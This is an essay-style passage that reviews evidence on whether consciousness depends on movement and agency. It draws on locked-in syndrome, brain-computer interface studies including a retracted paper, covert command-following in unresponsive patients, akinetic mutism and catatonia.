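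The interviews were about communication, and nobody tested the participants' eyesight. But several participants use eye-trackers or letter boards, which they have to see to use. If seeing required regular practice at moving around, people who had not moved around for decades ought to see very badly, and nothing in their answers suggests that they do.

A sensorimotor theorist could reply that these people still move their eyes, and that eye movement may be the kind that matters for vision. Whitham's volunteers could see while their eyes were still, but they had been paralysed for only about twenty minutes. The ideal test of this reply would be someone who saw normally after years without any eye movement. Such a person is hard to find, partly because eyes dry out when they no longer blink properly. A completely locked-in man who later received a brain implant had poor sight for this reason.

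People with the syndrome also continue to have feelings about their lives. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports the results of a survey of members of the French association for locked-in syndrome, which Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published in 2011. Of 65 respondents, 72 per cent said they were happy and 82 per cent were satisfied with their personal relationships, but only 21 per cent spent most of the day on things they considered important. Fifty-eight per cent would not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, and 7 per cent wished for euthanasia.

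Bruno's team had invited 168 people. Ninety-one replied, or 54 per cent, and the team had to discard 26 of the replies because they lacked answers about quality of life. People in despair may be less likely to join an association or complete a questionnaire. Nor could the survey include anyone who had chosen to die earlier. According to Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues (2024), in *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis*, up to 95 per cent of ALS patients in the United States do not have the operation that would let a ventilator keep them alive. (Most of Bruno's respondents had had strokes, so this applies to only some of the missing people.)

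The survey therefore does not show that 72 per cent of locked-in people are happy. But the bias hardly affects what it shows about consciousness, because an unhappy person is just as conscious as a happy one. A second survey makes it less likely that the happy answers reflected a passing mood. In *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) questioned 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013. Quality of life had stayed the same or improved for nearly three quarters of them, and it did not depend on how severe their physical handicap had been at the start.

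### How other people see a body that does not move

Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) note in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* that relatives and carers tend to think life with the syndrome is worse than patients say it is. Sometimes they doubt that much of a person is there at all. All eight of van Balen's locked-in participants had heard others talk about them instead of to them, and six had met people who assumed they had further impairments and spoke to them loudly or in simple words. In four interviews, healthcare workers compared such patients to a rag doll or something similar.

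One participant could not move any of her facial muscles for the first three to five years after her stroke. She cried a lot during that time because she had no way to show emotion or character. She said that without communication, "you might as well be a statue in the corner."

Van Balen's group also spoke to eight relatives. A woman whose mother had gone from communicating very little to not at all said, "I no longer see my mother." The daughter found it harder to think of her mother as a person, although until then even the smallest signal had been enough. The relatives felt diminished too, because the messages they received had shrunk to requests such as "cold" or "drink". The group concludes that reliable and expressive communication helps both sides see each other as full persons.

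This finding is about how people perceive one another. The daughter's view of her mother changed when the signals stopped, but nobody knows whether her mother's experience had changed. The woman with the motionless face was very unhappy during the years when she could not show it. Anyone who had judged her by her face would have made the mistake that Brodie seems to have made about his cat. Perhaps consciousness and movement seem inseparable to many of us because we rely on movement to recognize consciousness in others.

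### The enactivist reply

Kyselo and Di Paolo accept that locked-in people think. They say the syndrome means that anyone who considers the body crucial to the mind must explain what they mean by "body" and what it contributes when it cannot move. They examine three theories in turn to see whether they can explain this.

The sensorimotor theory explains perception in terms of skilled movement, but people with locked-in syndrome have very little of it left. Defenders of the theory could reply that the brain keeps the skill after the stroke, but Kyselo and Di Paolo object that the body would then matter only for its past role.

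According to the second theory, the extended mind, a tool outside the head, such as a notebook, can be part of a person's mind if it plays the right role in their thinking. Andrew Fenton and Sheri Alpert had applied this theory to brain–computer interfaces, devices that turn recorded brain activity into commands for a computer. In their view, such a device could extend a locked-in patient's mind beyond the body and so change the patient's self. Walter (2009), in *Locked-in syndrome, bci, and a confusion*, replied that a device does not become part of someone's cognition just because it helps them communicate or act. Kyselo (2011), in *Locked-in Syndrome and BCI*, agreed that the extended mind was the wrong theory for these patients.

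Kyselo and Di Paolo argue that this theory, like the sensorimotor theory, either fails to explain locked-in thought in bodily terms or explains it too loosely. If only the role something plays matters, the body has no special importance. A computer or a patient partner could take over from the hands, and perhaps the brain could manage without any of them.

They think enactivism succeeds because it defines the body differently. In *The body social* (Kyselo, 2014), Kyselo describes an autonomous system as a "self-generated, self-determined" network that is also precarious, which means roughly that its processes keep one another going and that it would fall apart if they stopped. Such a system has needs, so things in its surroundings can be good or bad for it. Responding to them as good or bad is what enactivists call sense-making. With those definitions, the reply runs as follows:

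1. To be embodied is to be a living, autonomous system, whether or not it moves its limbs.
2. To have a mind is to make sense of the world from the standpoint of such a system.
3. A locked-in person is still a living system and still makes sense of the world.
4. So a locked-in person is still an embodied agent.

Enactivists such as Thompson already used this conception of the body, so Kyselo and Di Paolo did not invent it to escape the objection. But if a person can be an embodied agent without moving, then movement is not a constituent of consciousness, which is what the argument from paralysis was meant to prove. Anyone who thought that perceiving is something we do with our eyes and hands has to give up that view. That leaves a different claim, about self-maintenance and sense-making, and no living patient can test the part about self-maintenance.

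Self-maintenance also does little to explain why these patients are conscious, because the same processes sustain someone in a deep coma. In both cases, machines and carers handle some tasks, such as breathing and feeding, and the patient's cells and organs do the rest. Self-maintenance could still be necessary for consciousness, but the difference between a locked-in patient and a comatose one would have to lie in sense-making.

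Sense-making is much harder to define in someone who cannot move. Enactivists often use the example of a bacterium that swims towards sugar and so treats it as food. We can see that the sugar matters to the bacterium because it swims. A locked-in man who is glad to hear his wife come in is certainly making sense of something, but he does so by recognizing her and feeling pleased. If sense-making is only this, saying that consciousness requires it comes close to saying that consciousness requires a conscious mind. To claim more, enactivists need to describe his sense-making without mentioning his experience, and then show that it involves the whole organism and could not happen in the brain alone. Thompson and Cosmelli argue for that conclusion on other grounds, but the locked-in patient does not add to their evidence.

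### Does the syndrome change what a self is?

In *The body social*, Kyselo argues that relations with other people help to make up a human self. She thinks the self is thoroughly social and the body mediates between it and others, whereas other theorists treat the body as the core of the self and society as its surroundings. One of her examples is locked-in syndrome, in which patients report fairly normal well-being even though their bodily capacities are drastically reduced.

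Philosophers have traditionally explained what a person is in terms of consciousness, self-consciousness and autonomy. Some now say that locked-in syndrome shows the weakness of that tradition and the need for a more interpersonal account. In *Locked-in syndrome: a challenge to standard accounts of selfhood and personhood*, Zahavi (2020) thinks they have exaggerated the syndrome's theoretical importance.

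The interviews give some support to each side. They show that losing contact with others seriously harms people's sense of who they are. One participant said he had felt "less of a person" at times. But he had to be conscious to feel that, and the traditional account can easily explain why he was a person throughout. The well-being surveys do not settle the question either. Relationships may be the reason some people are happy despite paralysis, but something can make a person happy without being part of what the person is. Even if Kyselo is right, her claim is about human selves and not about every creature that has experience.

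### The hypothesis that thought dies out

Almost everyone described so far could still move some part of their body. In the late 1990s, a locked-in patient first chose letters on a screen by changing the slow electrical activity that an EEG recorded from their brain. Researchers hoped the technique would also work for people who could not move at all.

Kübler and Birbaumer (2008), in *Brain–computer interfaces and communication in paralysis*, combined the results of 35 patients who had trained with brain–computer interfaces, 29 of whom had ALS. Seven were completely locked in, meaning they had no movement left, and none of them regained even yes-or-no communication. Among the other patients, the more severely paralysed did no worse than the rest, so performance did not decline steadily as movement was lost.

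One possible explanation is extinction, a concept from the psychology of learning. A rat that gets food by pressing a lever will eventually stop pressing if the food no longer comes. People likewise learn that their actions have effects, and in Birbaumer's view the thinking that leads to an action depends on the same kind of learning. A completely paralysed person may want the window open or the light off, but wanting it never makes any difference. If this hypothesis is right, the person eventually stops forming plans and goals.

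Silvoni and colleagues, who include Birbaumer, trace the extinction hypothesis to an old theory that thoughts result from movements, not the other way round. Birbaumer's *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* (2024) opens with a line from the psychologist Margaret Washburn: "Whatever interferes with tentative movements will inhibit all thinking." This is false of the moment of paralysis, because volunteers given muscle blockers go on thinking. But that evidence doesn't refute the extinction hypothesis, which predicts a slow loss. *Habit learning and brain-machine interfaces (BMI)* gives a milder version, suggesting that such thinking may die out "at least partially".

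If the hypothesis were true, intention would depend causally on the body, because it would need bodily results to keep it going. It would not follow that the patients had stopped having experiences. A man who no longer planned anything might still hear the radio and feel an itch, but he could not tell anyone. Communicating by any of these devices requires an intention to communicate, so a patient who had lost all intentions would produce the same results as one who had lost consciousness.

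The seven failures might also have simpler causes. ALS sometimes damages the frontal and temporal lobes and impairs thinking. *Optical brain imaging and its application to neurofeedback* cites recordings from the surface of the brain showing that deep sleep can become badly fragmented in complete paralysis. Unless researchers monitor alertness, they may be questioning someone who is asleep. A screen is also of little use to a person whose eyes no longer work properly. *Transition from the locked in to the completely locked-in state* (Ramos Murguialday, Hill and colleagues, 2011) concluded that only hearing and the sense of body position remained as channels for a brain-computer interface.

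### A retracted study and a patient who spelled

*Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, *PLOS Biology*, 2017) seemed to settle the question. It reported that four ALS patients, two completely locked in and two close to it, had answered questions by thinking "yes" or "no". Sensors on the scalp used light to measure changes in blood oxygen in the brain, and a computer classified the answers. It was supposedly right more than 70 per cent of the time on questions whose answers were known.

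Martin Spüler, a computer scientist at the same university, reanalysed the data and found no evidence that the patients had communicated. In 2019 the German Research Foundation concluded that Birbaumer and Chaudhary had committed scientific misconduct, partly because they had recorded the sessions incompletely. Both men rejected the finding, but the journal retracted the paper. The retraction removes the evidence that these four people could answer, but they may still have been thinking.

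Chaudhary and Birbaumer also worked on the next report, with researchers from other institutions. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes a man with ALS who was in his thirties and had a young son. As his eye movements weakened, he switched from an eye-tracker to a letter board, and then to a device that detected the electrical signals of his eye muscles. He last used that device successfully in February 2019. He had already used eye movements to agree to an implant, and in March surgeons placed two small grids of 64 electrodes each in the parts of his brain that control movement.

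For almost three months the man could not communicate through the implant. When the team asked him to move his hand, tongue or foot, or to imagine moving them, they found no consistent response in the cells they were recording. The cells did respond when someone else moved his fingers. On day 86 the researchers played him a tone whose pitch rose and fell with the firing rate of a few cells. He could change the pitch that day, and by day 98 he could match a target. He then used a high tone for "yes" and a low one for "no" to choose from groups of letters and single letters read out by a synthetic voice.

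From day 106 he could spell freely. He first copied his own name and the names of his wife and son as tests. Later he asked for a head massage, for goulash soup through his feeding tube, and for an album by the band Tool, played loud. On day 251 he told his son that he loved him. He managed about one letter a minute.

He tried to spell on 107 days and produced something intelligible on 44 of them. On another 28 days he did too badly in the warm-up to try. Three of the paper's authors judged what counted as intelligible, which is not ideal, and the spelling was often poor. But random signals would not spell requests for soup in German, even if someone picked out only the best days. In the training blocks before spelling, where each trial had a right answer, he got 4,936 of 5,700 trials right, or 86.6 per cent.

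It is less certain that he was completely locked in. When the team later averaged many recordings of his eyes, they found a slight difference between "yes" and "no" that was far too unreliable for communication. Chaudhary and colleagues admit that more sensitive measurements might have revealed remaining voluntary control. At the least, he had no movement that he or anyone else could use.

### What one patient can show

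Silvoni and colleagues say that a single patient could disprove the extinction hypothesis by learning to use a brain–computer interface after becoming completely paralysed, without having used the same system before. The man with the implant nearly meets these conditions. Controlling the tone was new to him, but he already knew the spelling system, and he had been completely paralysed for only about four months when he first succeeded. His case rules out the view that goal-directed thought ends when movement does, but such thought might still fade after several years. Silvoni and colleagues now want to reformulate the hypothesis to take account of the support a patient gets from other people as well as the length of the paralysis. A revised version would need to specify how long extinction takes, because otherwise its defenders could dismiss every success as too early.

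This man was completely paralysed and, until day 86, could not work the device, just like the seven patients of 2008. There is no good reason to think that he lacked goals or experiences until the researchers introduced the tone. Perhaps some of the seven would also have succeeded with a different method.

This patient's case shows that a person can have wishes, memories and affection with no useful control of any muscle. A single case cannot show how common this is among completely locked-in people, and the finding needs confirmation from a group without ties to the original researchers. The patient also chose letters by deliberately controlling a tone, so his case does not show that consciousness can exist without any agency.

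Later implants have worked far better, but in people who are less severely paralysed. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes a man with ALS whose device turned his attempts to speak into text with 97.5 per cent accuracy for more than eight months. He could still move his eyes and neck, so his success is not evidence for or against extinction.

Three of the relatives van Balen's group interviewed were close to someone with complete locked-in syndrome, and none of the three could still communicate with that person. One was the woman who said she no longer saw her mother. Her mother had used a brain–computer interface to call for attention, but it became unreliable and kept going off, until her daughter could not tell which calls were real. The daughter had no way of finding out whether her mother had stopped trying to call or the device had stopped detecting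 her attempts.

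## Unresponsive patients who follow instructions in a brain scanner

Some people survive a severe brain injury and wake from a coma, but then do nothing that anyone can interpret. Their brains have widespread damage, which may have destroyed consciousness, the ability to move, or both. Locked-in patients, by contrast, have usually lost little more than the pathway from brain to muscles. In this section, agency mainly means mental action, because patients in the best-known test have to imagine something on purpose.

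### How doctors judge awareness at the bedside

A person in a coma lies with closed eyes and cannot wake. Some patients then enter a vegetative state, in which they open their eyes and have periods of sleep and waking but show only reflexes. In a minimally conscious state, a patient sometimes does something that looks purposeful, such as reaching for an object or following a moving one with their eyes. Doctors tell the two states apart by looking for intentional action, which they take as a sign of consciousness, as the philosopher Zoe Drayson explains in *Intentional action and the post-coma patient*.

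A deliberate action is better evidence of consciousness than an automatic reaction. If a woman answers a ringing phone, the best explanation is that she heard it, but if she gets goosebumps, she may not have noticed the cold. Drayson points out that the absence of action is much weaker evidence that someone is unconscious. The surgical patients who woke under muscle blockers were conscious but could not move.

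A brain injury can hide awareness in several ways. *Unconsciousness or unresponsiveness in Akinetic Mutism?* (Comanducci, Casarotto and colleagues, 2023) lists damage to the nerves of the face and eyes or to the pathways for sensation or movement, blindness caused by injury to the visual cortex, and aphasia, the loss of language. A patient with aphasia might be able to squeeze a doctor's hand but not understand the request to do so. *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness* (Coppola, 2023) notes that misdiagnosis of these patients is common.

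### Imagining tennis

Neuroscientists first looked for awareness in the brain's reactions to sights and sounds. They found that the brains of some vegetative patients responded differently to familiar and unfamiliar faces, and to speech and meaningless noise. Drayson explains that these responses were not enough to show awareness. Other researchers had detected a response to the meanings of words in people under anaesthesia and in a coma, so a brain can apparently respond to meaning without consciousness.

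In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues tested whether a 23-year-old woman in a vegetative state could follow instructions. She had been in that state for five months after a head injury. The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood flow and oxygen that accompany brain activity.

A recorded voice told the woman to imagine playing tennis. Thirty seconds later it told her to relax, and after another thirty seconds it gave the next instruction. In the other task she had to imagine walking from room to room in her house. She received each instruction ten times.

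When healthy people imagine playing tennis, they activate the supplementary motor area, which helps plan coordinated movements. Imagining a walk round the house activates other regions, including one that people use to navigate. The woman's brain showed the same two patterns, and Owen's group could not statistically distinguish her responses from those of twelve healthy volunteers. They concluded that she was conscious "beyond any doubt".

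Parashkev Nachev and Masud Husain, and separately Daniel Greenberg, suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" might have set off the woman's brain activity automatically. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007) replied in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* that automatic responses to words last a few seconds and occur in regions that process words. The woman's activity lasted the full thirty seconds, until she was told to rest, and occurred in the regions for imagining movement and places. They also scanned a healthy volunteer who heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" without being told to imagine anything, and found no sustained activity in those regions.

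One volunteer is a very small control group, and a damaged brain might react to words differently from a healthy one. The length of the responses is better evidence, but it does not rule out an automatic explanation, although Owen and colleagues claimed it made one "impossible".

A second experiment makes that explanation much less likely. In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues found that four of 23 patients with a diagnosis of vegetative state could change their brain activity by following the imagery instructions. The researchers then asked one apparently vegetative patient yes-or-no questions, which the patient answered by imagining tennis for one reply and a familiar place for the other. A question such as "Do you have any brothers?" mentions neither tennis nor a familiar place, so its words cannot trigger the right pattern. To answer correctly, a person has to understand the question, remember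 the fact, recall which scene stands for which reply, and keep imagining that scene.

### How many patients respond

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 353 adults tested at six specialist centres between 2006 and 2023. Each patient had a bedside examination and at least one scanner or EEG test of whether they could follow instructions. Some tests asked patients to imagine playing tennis, while others asked them to open and close a hand or to imagine doing so.

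The patients included 241 who had shown no response to commands at the bedside. Sixty of them, or 25 per cent, responded to commands on fMRI, EEG or both. Neurologists call this cognitive motor dissociation. It is the best-known form of covert awareness, which is awareness that brain measurements reveal in a patient who shows no response at the bedside.

Doctors already considered 101 of the 241 people minimally conscious because they did things such as following an object with their eyes. The other 140 had a diagnosis of coma or vegetative state, and 28 of them, or 20 per cent, responded. These 28 matter most here because nobody had seen them do anything purposeful.

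Earlier studies had mostly found covert responses in 10 to 20 per cent of patients. None of these figures measures the proportion among unresponsive patients in general. Many people joined Bodien's study because their relatives had heard of it and contacted the researchers, according to the Harvard Gazette's *International study detects consciousness in unresponsive patients* (2024). Patients tested long after their injuries had to have survived until then and have access to one of a few advanced centres. The proportion who responded also ranged from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another.

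The tests also miss many people. Another 112 patients in the study could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, but only 43, or 38 per cent, responded on fMRI or EEG. Even among healthy volunteers, 70 to 100 per cent responded, depending on the study. Squeezing a hand once is probably easier than repeatedly imagining playing tennis for half a minute in a noisy machine. These patients' alertness also varies from hour to hour, and the researchers set strict thresholds to avoid false positives.

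A failed test is poor evidence that a patient is unconscious. If the tests had missed the same share of command-followers in both groups and had never given a false alarm, about 65 per cent of the 241 would have been able to follow commands. This is not an estimate of the true figure, because there is no good reason to think the tests missed the same share in both groups.

More worryingly, fMRI and EEG agreed about which patients were responding barely more often than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Bodien's group found scores between 0.02 and 0.04. Patients may have drifted in and out of awareness between tests, or the methods may detect different abilities.

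The number of tests also mattered. Among the 241 patients, 18 per cent of those who had only fMRI responded and 13 per cent of those who had only EEG, compared with 46 per cent of those who had both. Even if the two tests had never detected a response in the same person, the first two rates would add up to only 31 per cent, so the patients who had both tests, or the centres that tested them, probably differed in other ways as well.

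Doctors should therefore be cautious about a single positive result in one patient. Earlier studies found, however, that patients who respond covertly tend to recover faster and do better a year after their injury, which would be surprising if the responses were noise. This pattern does not prove that they were conscious when tested, since a less damaged brain might both respond to instructions and recover well. The review *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* reports that researchers have also found covert responses in intensive care soon after an injury, when families may be deciding whether to continue life support. But few hospitals can offer the tests, and there are no professional guidelines for carrying them out.

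### Do the responses show intention?

If these patients are following instructions, they are conscious even though doctors can detect no bodily action. But they still have agency, since imagining a tennis match when asked is a mental action, and trying to close a hand involves an intention even if the hand stays still. The scanner tests therefore cannot identify anyone who is conscious but unable to perform even mental actions.

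Some philosophers doubt that the patients are acting at all. Drayson accepts that the woman in Owen's experiment may have been imagining tennis, but asks whether she was doing so on purpose. People can recall a piece of music deliberately, but it can also come to mind without their trying. Similarly, hearing about tennis might have made the woman imagine a match without her intending to. Owen's group thought it was enough to rule out an automatic reflex, but Drayson argues that a mental event can be neither a reflex nor an intentional act.

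She proposes scanning healthy people while images of tennis come to mind without their trying, and comparing the results with scans of people imagining tennis deliberately. She recognizes that this would be very hard, because anyone who followed an instruction to let the images come would be imagining on purpose.

Drayson's alternative is less plausible when someone answers questions. A question about brothers might make a person think of a brother, but it probably wouldn't make them think of the scene that stands for the right answer unless they were using the code. Her objection remains serious for the many patients who have only shown different responses to different instructions.

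The philosopher Colin Klein thinks that the responsive patients are probably conscious, but that their responses do not show intentional agency. In *Consciousness, Intention, and Command-Following in the Vegetative State* (2017), he compares them with people who have severe akinetic mutism, which makes them unable to form and maintain intentions to act.

In *Consciousness in the persistent vegetative state*, on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Neil Levy compares unresponsive patients with people who have akinetic mutism. The two groups have damage to much the same parts of the brain. People with akinetic mutism do not act on their own initiative, but with the right prompt they may read something and answer questions about it. A patient in a scanner gets a prompt every time, so the test cannot show whether they could form an intention without one.

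Healthy volunteers in the scanner also imagine tennis only because someone asks them to, and they are clearly performing an action. Levy replies that a real agent can also behave flexibly and without a prompt, and that these patients have not shown they can. But this sets a high standard. In a comment on Levy's post, a researcher at Owen's university noted that the usual bedside scales also treat obeying a request as a sign of consciousness. If a prompted response in the scanner does not count, a prompted squeeze of the hand may not count either. Levy partly agrees, and is sceptical about the responses doctors use to diagnose a minimally conscious state.

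Klein and Levy also disagree about consciousness. According to Levy, Klein relies on people with milder akinetic mutism who describe a strangely empty awareness, and on some who remember their surroundings after recovering. Levy doubts that this evidence applies to patients who can report nothing. He adds that people might later recall information that their brains had stored but that they had not experienced at the time.

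Klein's view would support the claim that consciousness does not require agency, because it describes patients who are conscious but may form no intentions. But their apparent intentions were the main reason for believing that they were conscious. A more clearly deliberate response is stronger evidence of consciousness, but a weaker example of consciousness without agency. Drayson's objection raises a similar problem. If images of tennis simply came to the woman and she experienced them, she was conscious without performing a mental action, but brain activity alone cannot show that she experienced them.

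### Tests that ask for nothing

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by looking for consciousness without asking the patient to do anything. In 2014 Lorina Naci and colleagues showed a short Alfred Hitchcock film to healthy people and to two unresponsive patients. As the healthy viewers followed the plot, activity in parts of their frontal and parietal lobes rose and fell at similar moments. One patient's activity followed the same pattern, and Naci's group concluded that this patient was having a similar experience of the film.

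Their conclusion assumes that the shared activity comes from consciously following the story. Brains process a good deal of language without consciousness, and *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* classifies patients whose brains merely process speech separately from those who follow commands. Following a suspenseful plot also requires remembering who knows what and working out what might happen next, which makes unconscious processing a less likely explanation. But keeping track of a plot may itself be a mental action, in which case these patients would still be exercising agency. The test also requires working sight or hearing, so a conscious patient with neither would fail.

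A test with magnetic pulses avoids these requirements. Researchers hold a coil against the head and send a brief pulse into the brain's outer layer, while electrodes record how the resulting activity spreads. In someone who is awake, the pulse usually sets off a complex pattern, because brain regions respond differently but also affect one another. In deep sleep, it tends to produce a simple, slow wave. The perturbational complexity index scores the pattern's complexity, roughly by measuring how much a computer can compress it. A score above 0.31 at any stimulated site counts as evidence of a capacity for consciousness.

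Comanducci and colleagues used the test on a 65-year-old woman after a severe brain haemorrhage. In repeated examinations over five weeks, she was awake but showed only reflexes, and her ordinary EEG looked like that of a vegetative patient. In the third week, pulses to the right and left parietal lobes produced scores of 0.34 and 0.33, while a pulse to the frontal lobe, near the damage, produced a score of only 0.25. She began to handle objects in the sixth week and to follow things with her eyes in the eighth. The team concluded that she had been conscious but had complete akinetic mutism.

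Her scores were only just above the cut-off, and she might have regained consciousness between the test and her first purposeful movement. But the test predicted her recovery better than the bedside examinations or the ordinary EEG. It also didn't require her to understand anything, make an effort or pay attention, so it could in principle detect consciousness in someone who had no intentions. A high score would not prove that a conscious patient had no intentions, because a motionless person who was thinking could get the same score.

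The magnetic test still depends indirectly on action, because researchers had to calibrate it on people whose consciousness they could establish from reports or other voluntary behaviour. In *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness*, Shea and Bayne describe such behaviour as the usual evidence of consciousness. To use the test on someone who has never responded, researchers must assume that complexity goes with consciousness in that person too.

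Extending a test in this way is normal. Doctors can check a pregnancy test on women whose pregnancies later become obvious, and then trust it in the first weeks, when nothing is visible, because they know that a visible bump is a result of pregnancy and not part of it. Someone who thinks agency is part of consciousness would deny that the two cases are alike, and would say that a high score in a patient without agency shows only that the test has failed. Accounts from people who lost the will to act and could later describe what it was like would help answer that objection.

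## Patients who lose the will to act

The anaesthetists in Schuller's study wanted to move and could not. Some kinds of brain damage instead leave the nerves and muscles working but take away any urge to use them. Patients can sometimes describe this, either because they recovered or because they still answer questions. Agency here means intention and mental action, which the paralysed volunteers and locked-in patients still had.

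### Akinetic mutism

Someone with akinetic mutism lies awake but hardly moves or speaks. Unlike patients in a coma, people with the condition often watch whoever is in the room. This makes them easy to confuse with people who have locked-in syndrome. According to *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury*, people with akinetic mutism usually have normal muscle tone and reflexes, and may swat a fly or answer a ringing telephone. A locked-in person can do neither, however much they want to. (Drayson uses answering a telephone as an example of deliberate action, so it is odd that people who start almost nothing else will do it.)

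Kurukumbi, Dang and colleagues distinguish two main types of akinetic mutism in *Unique Presentation of Akinetic Mutism and Coexisting Thyroid Storm Relating to Stroke* (2014). One makes patients drowsy and comes from damage to the top of the brainstem and the structures just above it. The other comes from damage in and around the anterior cingulate cortex, a strip on the inner face of each frontal lobe. The neurologist Darby and his colleagues mapped 28 lesions that had caused akinetic mutism and found them in many places, but all within one network of regions connected to the anterior cingulate.

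The condition can be temporary. *Reversible Akinetic Mutism after Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Haemorrhage* describes two patients who developed it after an artery burst in the brain and recovered quickly. Scans showed no permanent damage to the cingulate, and their doctors suspected that swelling and pressure had temporarily stopped it working. Medical Xpress (2020) describes Richard, a young Dutchman who could not talk, eat independently or move spontaneously after his brain ran short of oxygen. His doctor, Willemijn van Erp, said he clearly saw and heard the staff. A sleeping pill brought a temporary recovery, so his brain must have kept much of what it needed to act.

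### Two women who said nothing

The neurologists Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman with damage in and around the anterior cingulate. Francis Crick retold her case in a passage that Molloy posted to an internet mailing list. She lay quietly in bed, looking alert, and followed people with her eyes. She never spoke spontaneously, but she nodded as if she understood questions and could slowly repeat words and sentences. After a month she had largely recovered. She said that being unable to communicate had not upset her. She had followed conversations but not joined in because she had "nothing to say", and her mind had been "empty". Crick immediately thought that she had lost her will.

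Damasio drew a bleaker conclusion about a patient he calls L, who lay still and mute for six months after a fairly minor stroke. She later told him she had felt no desire to speak or move. According to Time magazine, he thinks "there had not been much mind at all", and nothing that resembled consciousness.

An empty mind could be one without any experience or one without thoughts of its own. The first woman's account fits only the latter, since she had to hear and understand a conversation to follow it. L's account is less informative. Her lack of desire does not show that she lacked experience, because someone lying in a warm bath may want nothing and still feel the warmth.

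### Loss of self-activation

In 1981 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described a 25-year-old businessman who became almost completely inactive after a wasp sting led to brain damage. He would lie awake for hours, asking no questions and showing no interest in anyone. But he could still play bridge at a high level if someone got him started.

*Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) reported three patients with a similar loss of initiative after toxic brain damage. They had normal intelligence and little or no difficulty moving. Scans showed damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, mainly in the globus pallidus. The basal ganglia are deep brain structures that help to start and select actions. The syndrome overlaps with akinetic mutism, which *A Case of Bilateral Globus Pallidus Infarction Onset With Mental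 Disorder* reports in a patient with strokes in the globus pallidus.

Laplane and Dubois (2001), in *Auto-Activation Deficit*, add that patients typically say their minds are empty when nothing is stimulating them. They still feel things, however. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes an 18-year-old woman whose parents left her sitting in the shade on a beach. When the sun moved round and shone on her, she felt the heat but stayed where she was for several hours and suffered second-degree burns. Nobody was prompting her, so her experience did not depend on a prompt, although her description of it presumably did.

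Mr. M stopped swimming in his pool and sank to the bottom. He knew he was drowning and that a few kicks would save him, but he did nothing until he saw his daughter dive in. He told his family, "I just didn't want to swim anymore."

Such patients also lose most of their emotions. A retired teacher, once fun-loving, recognized that her nephew's death was tragic but said it was "not such a big deal". Their minds can still be active, however. One man could not stop counting the ceiling tiles, though nobody had prompted him and he apparently did not choose to.

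Isabelle Arnulf and colleagues woke people with this syndrome from REM sleep, the stage in which vivid dreams are most common, to see whether they had experiences that began without their initiative. According to Medical Xpress' *Dreaming is still possible even when the mind is blank* (2013), even patients whose minds were blank during the day sometimes reported dreams. The researchers concluded that activity from lower in the brain sets off dreams without the deliberate thinking that these patients had lost. The result suggests that the patients could have experiences without deliberately starting them. It does not show that dreams involve no mental action, since dreamers often feel that they are doing things.

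### What people remember of catatonia

Catatonia is a disorder of movement and behaviour that can accompany schizophrenia, depression and other illnesses. In catatonic stupor, people may stay motionless and mute for hours. Many recover with treatment and can say what happened.

Dawkins, Cruden-Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Catatonia Psychopathology and Phenomenology in a Large Dataset*, searched the London medical records of 1,456 patients with catatonia. Only 68 records included anything about the patient's experience. Twenty-four of these included an account the patient gave afterwards, and in 21 of them the patient remembered some of the episode. A third of the 68 patients expressed fear. Nearly three quarters gave some reason for their behaviour. One man said he had been mute because voices told him his head would explode if he moved.

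That man was carrying out an intention to keep still. He was terrified, but he may have been as much an agent as anyone else who chooses not to move. Others had intentions that they could not carry out. One of 30 recovered patients in South Africa recalled wanting to move and express himself but being unable to (Zingela, Stroud and colleagues, 2022, *The psychological and subjective experience of catatonia*). Catatonia therefore provides good examples of consciousness without movement, but often not of consciousness without will.

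Twenty-four of Zingela's 30 patients remembered missing their families, and 13 remembered deep sadness. The study had no control group, and hospital patients often miss their families, so these feelings may not have come from the catatonia. The 30 came from a group of 44 catatonic patients, and researchers had recorded stupor in only 16 of the 44, so many of the memories may not be of lying or sitting motionless.

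### How far to trust the reports

Asking Laplane's patients what is on their minds interrupts the state researchers want to know about, so the patients have to describe the moments before someone spoke to them. Prompting has only a temporary effect, and according to *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, patients followed over the long term did not significantly recover their initiative. Researchers therefore cannot usually wait for patients to recover and then ask them what the state was like.

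People who recover from akinetic mutism have to describe weeks or months of it from memory. Anyone remembers little of a long, uneventful period, so a patient who had many thoughts may remember few of them and say her mind was empty. *Episodically Remitting Akinetic Mutism Following Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* describes a man who followed simple commands but otherwise stayed wherever someone put him. Several times he became himself again for a while, usually after a seizure. During one of these recoveries he asked about the sale of his fishing boat but refused to believe he had had a stroke. He may have remembered little of his illness, but that would not show that he had been unconscious throughout it.

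Some patients who lack initiative also invent memories without meaning to. De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues (2008) describe one in *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome*. According to *The catatonic dilemma expanded*, patients who have recovered from catatonia often say, wrongly, that they had been behaving normally.

Dawkins's group could compare what five patients said during catatonia with what they said later. In four cases, the two accounts shared a theme. During the episode, one of these four patients described a force pushing him away, and afterwards he spoke of a bungee cord pulling him back from the door. This is some reason to trust the gist of such memories, though people who remembered nothing were probably less likely to have an account in their notes.

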